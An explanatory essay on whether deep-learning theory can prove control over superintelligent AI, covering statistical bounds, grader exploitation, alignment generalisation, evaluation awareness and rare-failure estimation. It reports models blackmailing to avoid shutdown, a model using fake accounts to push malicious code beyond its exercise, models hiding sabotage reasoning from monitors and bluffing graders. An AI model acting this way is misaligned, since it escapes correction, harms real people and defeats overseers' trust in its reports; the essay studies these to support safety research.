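# Can deep-learning theory give guarantees about controlling superintelligent AI?

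## What would count as a guarantee about a trained AI system?

Deep-learning theory is the mathematical study of how neural networks learn and how they behave after training. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and AI agents, and engineers still build them largely by trial and error. Some researchers hope that theory could one day provide guarantees, meaning proofs that an AI system will stay within stated limits even if it is more capable than the people in charge of it.

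### How a neural network learns

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The network consists of layers of simple computing units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter or weight, and the largest language models have trillions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network may pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into objects or faces. The network learns these steps during training.

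Training needs a score. A loss function turns the network's mistakes on a set of examples into a single number, and lower is better. For a language model, the usual loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The training program works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size (the "learning rate"), one step is:

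θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

A network with one parameter can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose it multiplies its input by θ, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 8θ − 24. Starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of η = 0.05, the slope is −16, so the first step moves θ to 1.8, and the second moves it to 2.28. The loss falls from 16 to 5.76 to about 2.07, and further steps bring θ close to the correct value, 3. Training a large network applies the same procedure to billions of parameters at once.

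*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can record every weight and gradient in a neural network. It attributes the difficulty of understanding these networks to their complexity, since the parts interact in ways that nobody can yet follow. That is why *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, can still describe the models as largely black boxes.

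Training data are the examples used to set a network's parameters. A network might do well on those examples by memorising them, so engineers measure its performance on others they have held back, called test data. Generalisation is how a model behaves on examples it was not trained on. Classical theory assumes that old and new examples come independently from one source, described as a probability distribution. Gan and colleagues note that text from the web does not fit this assumption. The source also often changes between training and use, a problem known as distribution shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

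### Superintelligence, control and alignment

A superintelligent system is an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities from a meeting of scientists and officials, requires performance far beyond human level at any cognitive work.

Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct or stop a system, including in situations they have not tested. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Usage varies, though. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reserves the word "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening in it,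 and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for never defining the word.

An aligned system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer's aims as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safeguards might also control an unaligned system. A theorist could therefore try to prove something about the system's tendencies or about the safeguards around it, though it is disputed whether any safeguards would be strong enough for a highly capable system.

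### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever the listed assumptions hold. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes this as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M has the property P given the assumptions D about the data. The proof cannot show that the assumptions are true of the world. Wing asks how anyone can trust a description of data that, by definition, nobody has seen.

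A proof also cannot show that P is what people wanted. *AutoAssumption* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to find algorithms for machine-learning software. It notes that Lean checks the proof against the problem statement, but that a person must still confirm the statement means what it should.

Five questions help to pin down any particular claim:

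1. Which property does the proof establish?
2. Over which inputs does it hold, and on average or in the worst case?
3. Is it about one trained network, a training method, or a whole system in its surroundings?
4. Can anyone know it before training, or only afterwards?
5. Is it an exact proof, a statement about a limit, or a tested prediction?

The property needs a mathematical definition, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists finding one as the first verification challenge. The right definition can depend on the job. In Wing's example, a program that recognises cars should ignore a dent in a car door when used on the road, but detect it when used on a factory's inspection line. Wing adds that some desirable properties, such as transparency, have no formal definition yet and may never get one. Similarly, according to *AutoAssumption*, a proof can show that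 one memory-management algorithm uses less memory than another, but researchers can only measure the quality of a language model's answers, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that no one fully understands.

A proof about ordinary software often covers all possible inputs, showing for example that the program returns a positive number for every whole number a user enters. Wing observes that nobody would want this for a learned model, because the model is meant to work only on the kinds of data that the world produces. A guarantee about the model therefore has to specify which kinds. A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount in each pixel, so a single failure refutes it. An average-case claim weights inputs by how often they occur, so one rare failure barely changes the average.

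It matters what a guarantee covers because people rarely use a network on its own. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) arrange AI-based systems in five levels and ask how guarantees at the lower levels could combine into one about the entire system. For example, knowing the error rate of a car's camera network isn't enough to show that the car is safe, because its safety also depends on the brakes, the planning software and the traffic.

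Some proofs cover whole machines. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses recorded runs of a vision-guided machine to build a simplified model of it, with a range for each uncertain probability, and then checks that the model is safe with a stated probability. A theorem extends this result to the real machine, at a confidence level that accounts for the chance that the recorded runs were unrepresentative. The theorem requires the runs to be independent and to come from the environment where the machine will operate. A guarantee about a training method would be broader in another way, because it would cover any network the method produced.

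The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* separates properties that engineers build into a design from properties that they check on the finished model. It describes one design that ensures a network never underestimates certain quantities, for tasks where an underestimate would be dangerous. Programs such as Reluplex check finished models. Reluplex examines a trained network and returns either a proof or a counterexample, though at the time it could not handle the leading networks. Timing matters for safety if the system is dangerous, because a check done after training begins only once the system already exists.

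The last question is how firmly the claim applies to real networks. An exact proof applies to a network of a given size and a given amount of data. A limit statement describes what happens as some quantity, such as the number of units in each layer, goes to infinity. By itself, it may not show how close a real network is to that limit. A tested prediction is supported by experiments whose results agreed with a calculation.

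### A worked example: 299 road signs

Suppose a company has trained a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to name road signs in photographs. The company wants to prove, with 95% confidence, that the classifier errs on at most 1% of new images from the same source. It can do this by collecting 299 fresh images from that source, independently of one another, if the classifier gets every one right.

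If the true error rate were 1%, the classifier would get any one image right with probability 0.99, and all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely. So a classifier with a true error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the general rule that after m test examples without an error, the true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the company therefore needs 300 images with no mistakes. A slightly sharper formula in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/m), reduces this to 299. If the classifier makes one mistake, the company needs 473 images for the same guarantee. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters,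 so the proof works equally well for networks of any size.

The five questions have definite answers for this theorem. The property is agreement with the correct label. The inputs are images from the same source, and the guarantee holds on average over them. The object is one trained network, which the company must finalize before it looks at the test images and must test again if it retrains. The company can get the guarantee only after training. The proof is exact for 299 images and doesn't rely on a limit.

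That exactness avoids a problem with a common shortcut that Langford describes. The shortcut treats the observed error rate as following a bell curve, an approximation that becomes accurate as the number of test examples goes to infinity. When a classifier makes no errors on the test, the shortcut gives a margin of error of zero, as if the classifier could never fail.

Langford names independence as the only assumption in this model that nobody can verify, and it is easy to violate. Consecutive frames from a moving car show the same sign, so 299 of them amount to little more than one test. The 95% describes how often the procedure protects the company from an unlucky draw of test images, not the chance that the classifier will be right about the next sign.

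The theorem's 1% limit does not hold for images chosen by an adversary. Bensalem and colleagues write the error rate as a sum over all possible inputs, in which each input that the network gets wrong counts in proportion to how often it turns up in use. The theorem limits only this sum. An adversary can look for any input that the network gets wrong, including images that the source would almost never produce and that add almost nothing to the sum. Such images are not hard to make. Wing cites experiments in which graffiti on a stop sign, or noise added to a picture of a harmless skin lesion, made classifiers give the wrong answer. Leading AI systems have the same weakness. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports a competition that produced more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. About three million test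 images without an error would lower the bound to one mistake in a million, but it would still limit only the average error rate.

The guarantee also stops applying if the images come from a different source. Suppose one photograph in 200 comes from a night drive, and the classifier gets every night image wrong and all the others right. Its true error rate is 0.5%, so the claim of "at most 1%" is correct. It would pass the 299-image test about 22% of the time, when the sample happened to contain no night images. On a vehicle that drives only at night, the same classifier would get every image wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only bounds the error rate on the original mix of images.

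### Proving bounds and predicting measurements

Much current work in deep-learning theory does not try to prove bounds. Simon and colleagues, who propose a physics-like theory of training called "learning mechanics", favour "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds" and want calculations that match experimental measurements.

One of their success stories concerns the learning rate. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider (has more units per layer), and searching for it on a large network takes a lot of computation. By studying networks of infinite width, theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Experiments with language models of different widths agree with this, and confidence in the method rests on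 those experiments. Simon and colleagues add that the theory concerns the infinite limit and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people actually use.

A bound holds whenever its assumptions do, apart from any small stated chance of failure, but it may be far too loose to be useful. A prediction may be very accurate in the cases experimenters have tried, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate in others. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or specially constructed cases, and they want it to be explicit about where. They compare the infinite-width method with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which still describes a real container of gas well. The law gives the pressure but not the path of any one molecule, and people trying to control an AI system are often worried about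 one particular action in one particular situation.

A full guarantee of control over a superintelligent system would have to meet a demanding standard on all five questions. It would have to establish that people can direct, correct or stop the system, and nobody has settled how to state that property mathematically. It would have to hold in the worst case, across situations that no one has tested, and for the whole system together with the people and machines around it. Ideally it would be available before training ended, and it would be exact. Current methods are a long way from this even for existing AI. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* concludes that proofs and numerical bounds cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

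## Why might the ability to control AI fall behind what AI can do?

The lack of proofs would be less worrying if practical control over AI systems were improving as fast as the systems' abilities. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the means of detecting a loss of control have not kept pace. A mild version of this claim is that control improves more slowly than capability, while a stronger version is that control gets worse as capability rises, because methods that work on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones.

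### Capability is easier to score

Many AI abilities can be scored automatically. For example, a computer can test a program or check a mathematical proof. Developers can run different versions of a model on thousands of such tasks, see which does best, and train directly for higher scores. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic provided results on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

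Control is harder to score because it concerns situations that developers have not met and often cannot stage. They cannot, for example, repeatedly give an AI a real chance to escape its operators and count how often it tries. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the difficulty with a network that recognises forks. Developers might test it on a new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle. Most AI evaluations differ from the training examples by about this much. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, differs far more. A model trained as a chatbot would face a similarly large change if it ran the world, and developers would be hoping that it still behaved well.

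Some parts of control can be scored, and AI can speed up progress on those too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that didn't reduce the models' capabilities. But Anthropic describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

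### Training against a weaker supervisor

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. Once the model is good enough to exploit the grader's mistakes, training can strengthen that behavior too.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength at the board game Go soon learns moves that work only because the opponent is weak, and then loses badly to strong players. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed the same bad habits in his own play after facing too many weak opponents. The training rewarded wins against one particular player, which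 at first was a good substitute for skill at Go, but with enough training the program learned to beat that player while playing Go badly.

A small calculation shows how a fallible grader can have the same effect. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a task with probability p. When it fails, it can either admit this, which earns nothing, or bluff with a persuasive wrong answer, which the grader accepts with probability q. Admitting failure gives an average reward of p. Bluffing gives p + (1 − p)q, so the extra reward for bluffing is:

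(1 − p)q

If a model solves 20% of its tasks (p = 0.2) and graders accept 30% of its bluffs (q = 0.3), bluffing on the tasks it can't solve adds 0.24 to its average reward. For a better model with p = 0.8 and the same q, bluffing adds 0.06, so higher capability can reduce the incentive to bluff. But developers tend to give better models harder tasks, which lowers p, and graders find those tasks harder to check, which raises q. If p falls back to 0.2 and q rises to 0.9, bluffing adds 0.72. Giving some reward for an honest admission of failure would help, but graders would still have to recognise the bluffs.

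Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour in today's models to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. It also says that character training, which tries to give a model good general dispositions, has not fixed the problem in practice.

Go programs became far better than people without any such collapse. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if developers build it with current methods, says in *The Problem* (2024) that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to beating any human in three days. However, AlphaGo Zero trained against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and the rules of Go always determined the winner. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, is meant to help graders keep up in a similar way. Irving says nobody can yet prove that these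 methods would work at superhuman levels, even in a simplified mathematical model. One obstacle is that an AI may produce an argument whose flaw neither it nor its critics can find.

### Good behaviour may not carry over

Irving's other example is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in about 2022 and trained mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the developers trained it on some poetry, it still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions, but it would also write racist poems. The developers could see the problem and change the training. This would be much harder in a new domain where people couldn't recognise bad behaviour, or where the first failure did lasting damage.

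Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenarios made the model an agent that could use tools and take actions.

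The researchers then tried different ways of closing the gap, mostly on the older model Claude Sonnet 4. In staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three kinds. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens (word fragments).

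A very different dataset worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, and never had to resist a temptation or use a tool itself. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on audits it did not target. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

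This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over from one kind of situation to another. It is weaker evidence about superintelligent systems, because people wrote the test scenarios and could easily tell which actions were wrong.

Other experiments were less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, trained one copy of a small model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three copies then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, they ranked in the expected order. On tests of agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and on one chat benchmark the copy trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the one trained on documents about good behavior.

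Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two results are compatible, since the studies used different models and documents and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. They suggest that developers cannot yet predict which training will carry over.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how a model should behave. The researchers used this effect to reduce misbehaviour by agents, but it also means that nobody can work out what a model has learned just by inspecting its alignment examples. In an interview presented by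 Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes small changes to training data that made models broadly malicious, even suggesting that users steal cargo from ships.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So researchers at Anthropic still regarded the problem as unsolved seven months after the company's *Teaching Claude Why*.

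### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that has this ability and can also deceive could look harmless in evaluations but act differently in use.

A test can become much less informative if models recognise it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work. They have a test that detects 80% of saboteurs and never flags a harmless model. If the new model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 2%. But if saboteurs usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it detects only 8% of them, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

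Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. A model that always suspected a test but always behaved the same way would not be a problem. Anthropic has tried to learn more about this effect by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these numbers and criticises Anthropic for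 giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. In this case, believing it was in a test went along with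 worse behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved far less often than Mythos 5 on one test of whether a model would overstep the limits of its test environment. Such an improvement could come from better training or from the model getting better at recognizing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic had disagreed about this in October, when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models.

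Developers can also monitor models in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. A common method is to have another AI read the model's written reasoning. AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and examined cases where it continued an act of sabotage already under way. In 65% of these cases, the model reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as benign, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. Evaluators could detect this only because the model had written down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without doing so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

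### Is human level a turning point?

All the experiments so far involve systems whose behaviour people can still mostly judge. Irving expects a "phase shift" once systems pass human level, after which supervisors could no longer reliably tell good work from bad. Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view when they discussed it in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought developers could train a model on good behaviour and scale it up, and the good behaviour would generalise.

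Greater capability also gives a system new options. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks, but they haven't tried to take over the world. Irving thinks this may be because they aren't able to, and sees no strong argument that a slightly misaligned model would become good once it could carry out larger plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that systems that learn to deceive for higher reward may appear aligned when they are not. There may also be little time to collect evidence near the point where larger plans become possible. MIRI notes that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

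Optimists point out that understanding what people want is itself an ability. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and the interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested to Irving that a much more capable model would surely see that a rule against racism also covers poems. Recent models give this view some support. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models misbehaved much less in unfamiliar situations than Sonnet 4.5 did, although their training had also improved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned", despite being very worried about future ones.

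There is also no single point at which AI reaches human level. MIRI itself expects weaker AIs to be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. If so, people will lose the ability to check AI's work in some fields before others, and they could learn from the first fields before they lose it in the last.

Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much. A model can also understand a rule without following it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

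Much depends on how models affect the successors they help to train. A well-behaved model might correct its successor's faults, while a flawed one might make them worse. Irving compares the first case to a basin that draws systems towards good behaviour. If each generation passed on 80% of its flaws, about 11% of the original flaws would remain after ten generations. If each generation instead increased them by 20%, they would be about six times as large. Good results from several generations below human level would not show whether flaws would shrink or grow above it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that a model's tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its own assessment.

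### What would it take to measure the gap?

To show that control is falling behind, researchers would need to measure controllability across successive models, as they already do for capability, but there is no agreed scale for it. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for measuring AI safety.

Such a scale would need to measure how often people succeed in directing, correcting and stopping a system, including when its task gives it a reason to resist. The test situations would have to be new to the system and unlike its training. Researchers would also have to estimate how much the system's behaviour changed when it suspected it was being tested. To draw conclusions about superintelligence, they would need to test supervisors who were less capable than the system by varying amounts, and measure how quickly control declined as the gap grew.

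Parts of this already exist. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and measured whether the models sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That covers noticing a problem, but people may still be unable to stop it.

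Counts of incidents are a poor substitute, because they depend heavily on how many opportunities the models had. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, with no others of similar severity. That is fewer than one in 100 million. In AISI's exercise, the rate of unsanctioned action was nine in 43, or about 21%. Anthropic's search covered many kinds of training and testing, and only about 2% of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, whereas every run in AISI's exercise had internet access and involved hacking. Neither rate measures how well people could control the same model in a situation nobody has yet tried.

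## Do we need proofs, or are testing and correction enough?

Developers could respond to untried situations by testing as widely as they can and fixing whatever goes wrong. Those who think this is not enough rely, in one form or another, on the following argument:

1. People could not reverse some failures of a highly capable AI.
2. Testing cannot rule out failures that are very rare, or that happen only in conditions missing from the tests.
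3. Only an argument about why a system behaves as it does can cover cases that nobody has tested.
4. Developers therefore need such an argument before they deploy the system.

The conclusion requires an argument, though that argument might be much weaker than a mathematical proof. Supporters of the conclusion disagree about how much weaker it can be.

### Failures that people cannot reverse

Correction works only if people can still respond after a failure. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) discuss thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. Regulators responded by demanding stricter trials, which repaired the drug safety system but could not undo the harm to the children. An AI failure would be worse in kind if it also left people unable to respond, for example by disabling the means of shutting the AI down.

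Nobody knows how likely that is. Most failures of today's AI are reversible, and for those it may be reasonable to test, deploy and repair. Safety engineers usually start by deciding how much risk is acceptable, which depends on the harm. Dietterich (2025) gives a figure of one death per 100 million hours for freeway driving.

The number of queries matters too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. A company might accept that rate for rude replies but not for irreversible actions.

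### How many tests would it take?

The test with 299 road signs illustrates a general rule. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20.) To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 billion trials in total.

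Three billion trials is a plausible number for a chatbot, since people already query language models billions of times a day. But a developer who gathers the trials from real use has already deployed the system. Someone also has to judge every answer, and the trials have to match the conditions in which the system will be used. Agents are harder to test because their tasks take longer. If each trial lasted an hour, 10,000 copies running without a break would need 34 years to complete three billion trials.

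In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA made this case about aircraft. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait, on average, about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would still give them a very poor estimate of the rate.

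Finding and fixing bugs through testing can be too slow to make software extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which engineers repeatedly tested a program and repaired it. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, it would have met the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

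Other specialists in software reliability agree about the limits of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Yet the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems. Testing is still the best way to find common faults.

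Extra trials don't help with a failure whose trigger is missing from the tests. Suppose a model always fails in a situation that comes up once in ten million uses but never in testing. Three billion clean tests would put the upper limit on its failure rate at one in a billion, when the true rate is 100 times higher. An AI that misbehaved only after it gained real power would be such a case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that differences between testing and use, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

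### Forecasting rare failures

Recent methods can estimate how often some rare failures happen using far fewer trials. A language model chooses each word at random from probabilities it calculates, so it can refuse the same request many times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

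Drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation, but a method called importance sampling needs fewer of them. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give some harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

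Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce them. For events rarer than one in ten million in the small model GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained copy, instead of billions of trials, usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the truth. However, the larger model they tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate covers one fixed prompt and one event named in advance. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

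*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each of many prompts is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous ones. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the pattern the researchers found, it should fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

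When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test what happens when people start using a model in new ways, and they never forecast the risk from more than a thousand times as many prompts as they started with.

Some exact results in this area can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search a prompt's possible continuations and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a proven lower limit. For an upper limit, they still rely on random samples and the same statistics as the 3/n rule.

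The second premise therefore needs a qualification, because developers can now estimate how likely some very rare failures are if they know what to look for and the conditions of use match the tests. They still cannot do this for unknown failures in unfamiliar conditions.

### Does reaching untested cases take a theory?

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that safety regulation works only where a causal theory connects test results to later performance. Regulators crash-test cars at about 50 km/h and don't need to test every speed, because Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) gives them reason to expect that a car that protects its passengers at that speed would also protect them at lower speeds.

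Stanovsky and colleagues see no such theory for neural networks. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of requests in which every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". A network could pass by refusing any request with that word, and later tell a child how to build a bomb because the child's question didn't include it. A longer list might contain some other accidental pattern. They therefore want a human to oversee every high-risk use of AI. Human oversight would be much weaker for a superintelligent system, because the overseer might be unable to judge its decisions.

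The theorist Mikhail Belkin makes a similar case in *The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk*, which Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes. Belkin calls a fundamental mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk", and finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems without understanding their principles. By theory, Belkin means finding measurable quantities and describing their patterns, as physicists do, "rather than proving rigorous theorems". Belkin thinks such a theory is feasible because networks seem to succeed by exploiting fundamental patterns in data rather than by luck.

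*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the point to alignment. Most current methods work by changing the data a model trains on, so developers need to understand how data shape the model's internal structure and its behaviour in new cases. The mixed results of alignment training so far suggest that developers don't yet understand this.

Still, the word "only" in the third premise is too strong. The law scholar Jonathan Zittrain gives the example of aspirin, which came into use in the late 19th century, though scientists could not explain how it worked until the late 20th. Doctors could rely on it in the meantime because new patients were much like earlier ones. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues likewise extend a measured trend without explaining why any particular prompt is dangerous.

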